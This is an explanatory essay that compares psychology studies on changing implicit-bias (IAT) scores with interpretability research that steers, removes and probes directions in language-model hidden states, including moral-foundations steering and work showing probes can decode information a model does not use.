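*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. It used network meta-analysis, a method from medicine that can compare procedures even if no single study tested them side by side. For example, if one study finds that procedure A lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations compared with a neutral task, and another finds that procedure B lowers them by 0.1, then A probably works better than B by about 0.2.

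Implicit scores changed most when procedures linked concepts (for example, by repeatedly showing Black faces with good words), gave people a goal or motive, or taxed their mental resources. Procedures that made people feel threatened, affirmed their sense of themselves or put them in a particular mood had the least effect. Even the effective procedures often changed scores by less than 0.30 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations would take Anna's D score from 0.5 to 0.38. Forscher and colleagues also found signs that the published effects were too large.

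Self-reports changed less than implicit scores did, and behavior hardly changed at all. The researchers also tested for mediation, meaning that a procedure changes behavior by changing implicit scores. The size of such an indirect effect is

indirect effect = effect of the procedure on the score × effect of the score on behavior

Changes in implicit scores did not account for changes in behavior or self-reports. This is evidence against the idea that reducing implicit bias will reduce discrimination, and it comes from a team that included Brian Nosek, who had long defended the IAT.

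### Nine ways to lower a race IAT score

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested how long such changes last. They took nine procedures that had lowered race IAT scores in earlier experiments and tried them on non-Black students, who took the test again some days later. These are the average D scores for some of the 1,021 students in the first study:

| What students did | D score just afterwards | D score at follow-up |
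|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Pressed a key whenever a Black face appeared with a good word | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Planned to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Learned how to fake the test | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Students came back after 3.3 days on average, and by then no procedure had a reliable effect. The first study was too small to rule out modest lasting effects, so Lai and colleagues repeated it with 5,295 students at 17 universities. Across the two studies, all nine procedures lowered scores immediately, but none still lowered them after a delay of several hours to several days. The procedures didn't change students' self-reported racial preferences either.

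Lai and colleagues included the lesson in faking as a sham, telling students to slow down on one pairing and speed up on the other. This lowered the average score more than any genuine procedure in the first study, though nobody would think it had made the students less prejudiced. Some of the other procedures may have worked partly in the same way, by changing the score but not the attitude. The students who read the story, for example, learned that the test was supposed to affirm that White is bad and Black is good, and were instructed to keep the story in mind while they took it.

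### What the failed interventions leave open

Defenders of implicit measures can reply that these procedures were too brief to test the theory. Only 17 of the 598 samples in the meta-analysis used a procedure that took more than one session. A few minutes of sorting faces may not do much against associations Anna built over decades. Only 16.5% of the samples included a behavioral task, and 82% consisted entirely of university students. In Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Lai acknowledges these limits and says researchers can't yet distinguish between the possible explanations. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* points out that the meta-analysis is specifically about change in implicit attitudes, and it leaves open whether the scores can predict behavior.

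Another reply is that the behavioral measures were too unreliable to detect a change. The data give this only limited support. In the 11 samples with behavioral measures from both before and after the procedure, the two results correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.35 for implicit measures. Although 11 samples is a small number, this suggests that the implicit measures were noisier, which would still make mediation harder to detect.

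The small size of the effects is a better defense. Implicit scores correlated with behavior at only 0.09 on average. If this correlation were entirely causal, a procedure that lowered implicit scores by 0.30 standard deviations should change behavior by 0.30 × 0.09, or 0.027 standard deviations. A simple two-group experiment would need about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. If the samples with a behavioral task were of average size, they included roughly 14,000 people in total, spread over many different procedures.

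So we should expect to see almost no change in behavior even if implicit attitudes cause some behavior. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against a large effect but not against a very small one. For someone who wants to reduce discrimination, a very small effect is hardly more useful than none. In Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*, Forscher says, "I don't think this research is ready for application", and argues that it shouldn't inform public policy in its current state.

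Longer studies would help, but they still couldn't isolate the effect of an association on behaviour. Psychologists can change an association only by showing or telling people things, which also affects their mood, their goals and their guesses about what the experiment is for. If months of training changed both Anna's D score and her behaviour, she might be acting differently because the training persuaded her to be careful.

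### Adding and removing a direction

Researchers who study language models can avoid much of this. They can leave the prompt and the weights alone, change one component of a hidden state, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They can also run the same prompt with and without the change, which is probably their greatest advantage over psychologists. A psychologist has to compare people who read the story with other people who didn't, because the same person can't be in both groups.

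The two basic interventions both use a direction, v, which is a list of numbers with a length of 1. It can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two averages. To steer a model, researchers add some amount of the direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strong the push is, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the direction, they calculate how much of it the hidden state contains and subtract exactly that:

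h′ = h − (v · h)v

For example, let the hidden state h be (1, 0.5, 2) and the direction v be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The component of h along v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Steering with α = 1 gives (1.6, 0.5, 2.8), which raises the component to 3.2. Removing the direction from the original h gives (−0.32, 0.5, 0.24), which has a component of 0.

Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change the answer, and removal tests whether the answer depends on what was already there. Both tests can mislead. *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of the characters that models play, favours steering because a model may represent the same thing in several places, so removing one copy can have little effect even if the model relies on the information. Steering doesn't have this problem, but it can produce hidden states that the model would never reach by itself, and researchers set its strength by convention.

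Researchers can check whether they have removed information from a model's hidden states by fitting a new probe to the altered states. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information is still there in another form, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model can give that answer without it.

### Steering moral answers

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of steering on moral questions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they collected about 200 short scenarios, and a similar number about breaches of mere convention. To find the direction for care, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the contrasting scenarios. They checked the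 directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern, and posts about a given concern tended to score higher on its direction.

The researchers then steered 14 models along each direction while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's ratings for the concern changed almost linearly with the steering strength. The ratings rose when the researchers added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

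How far the ratings moved depended on the model. Yu and colleagues measured the strength of the push relative to the hidden state and found that models kept their general abilities up to a strength of about 0.2. After Mistral 7B was trained as an assistant, its slope (the change in rating per unit of strength) was 2.62, so a push of 0.2 would change its ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale. Before that training, the slope was only 0.13, and the same push would change the ratings by less than 0.03 points. Assistant training also made Llama 3.1 8B easier to steer, raising its slope from 0.41 to 1.42, but it made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

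This is impressive compared with the results for people, because changing a model's hidden states shifted its answers in the predicted direction and in proportion to the change. The figure of 68 out of 70 is somewhat inflated, since the researchers steered each model at the layer where its ratings responded most regularly. More importantly, the study shows that hidden states can influence a model's answers to a questionnaire, whereas Forscher and colleagues wanted to know about behavior. A model that rates care more highly may or may not act more caringly in a long task.

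It's also unclear what the steering changed. The direction for care separates scenarios about care from other scenarios, so adding it might just make the model treat every question as being about care. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, with loyalty, authority and sanctity associated with conservatism, as they are in people. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared structure inside the models. It also means the directions affect more than the concerns they are named after.

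### Readable but unused

A probe can accurately detect information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with showing this clearly in 2021 through amnesic probing. They removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model then performed its task. A property that was easy for a probe to read was not necessarily important for the task. Klein cites several later works on the same point, including *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), in which Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava ran causal tests on models' representations of logical validity.

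Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The probe still separated true statements from false ones, with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a list of 16,384. This let them remove parts of the probe's direction as well as all of it.

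| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features that aligned with the probe and that the answer was sensitive to | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The first row shows that the model made some use of the direction the probe read. But the features that best matched the probe's weights affected the answers much less than the other two selected sets did. They moved the probe's score more than three times as far as the 16 features in the third row, yet flipped only half as many answers. A researcher could therefore lower a probe's score substantially without changing the model's behavior much, just as the lesson in faking lowered students' D scores.

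Removing the truth direction didn't make the model honest either. In a test of 800 statements, removing the features from the third row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to have been pushing the model toward the word "True", whether or not the statement was true. The study covers only one model and one layer, but its results are a reason not to predict an intervention's effect from the name of the probe.

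Sometimes steering along a probe's direction has no detectable effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed the Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) through eight stages of training. A probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly from the first stage on (AUC of at least 0.99), but steering along the probe's direction made no meaningful difference in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the variable, and the largest model's outputs reflected it well only at the last stage. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of how earlier gains and losses affect risk-taking, likewise found a direction in a Gemma model that was readable but did not control the model's answers.

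Such failures don't always mean that a model ignores the information. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined cases in which Minerva-7B went along with a false premise. A probe could distinguish true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy, but removing its direction changed the model's output in only 3 cases, the same number as in a control test with an unrelated word. Donnelly and colleagues also tried directions found with the Jacobian Lens, which were much more effective. The model evidently did contain something that sustained the falsehood, but the probe had found a different direction. Fitting a probe finds a direction that separates the examples well, but later layers may respond to another one.

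*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes work by Nadaf on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a direction to the hidden states changed the output even though three different methods had failed to read the answer from those states.

### What successful steering doesn't prove

Even when steering works, as it did for Yu and colleagues, it doesn't show that the model was already using the direction to form its moral answers. Similarly, wine can make a quiet person talkative, but this doesn't show that talkative people have been drinking. Steering adds something to the hidden state, and the later layers may respond to it even if it was absent, or had no influence, when the model answered normally.

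The two studies that used sparse autoencoders illustrate this. Yu and colleagues picked the ten features most closely aligned with each moral direction and added them to the hidden state. In 17 of 20 cases, this moved the questionnaire answers more than the full direction had. Tiwari and colleagues also picked the features most closely aligned with their probe, but removed them, and few answers changed. The studies used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the results are easy to reconcile, because a feature can be closely aligned without being active. Adding a large amount of a normally inactive feature can change the answer, even though removing it does nothing.

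The direction that changes behaviour most may not be the one the model uses to represent the concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared four ways of building steering directions for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model. The directions that changed behaviour most had been trained to do so, and they were almost at right angles to the features that represent the concepts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that a direction for whether a statement is plausible can also change a model's judgments of whether an argument is valid, and that a direction for validity can change its judgments of plausibility. Researchers who tested the plausibility direction alone, and only on validity judgments, might have mistaken it for the model's representation of validity.

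A more convincing test would stay within the range of hidden states that the model produces by itself. Researchers could compare the story of the mother who secretly reads her son's messages with a version in which she asks him first. They could measure the model's hidden state along the "wrong" direction for each story, then run the first story again with that value set to the second story's. If this moved the model's answer toward the one it gives to the second story, and equally large changes in random directions did not, that would be good evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

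But it matters which answer the researchers look at. In the original example, the probe indicated "wrong" and the model wrote that it depends. If the model still writes this after the researchers remove the direction, the judgment may have had no influence on anything, or it may affect only other behaviour, such as how sympathetically the model describes the mother or whether it would help her install spyware. If training has stopped the judgment from affecting the verdict, removing the direction should leave the verdict unchanged. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare the model's other responses with and without the direction.
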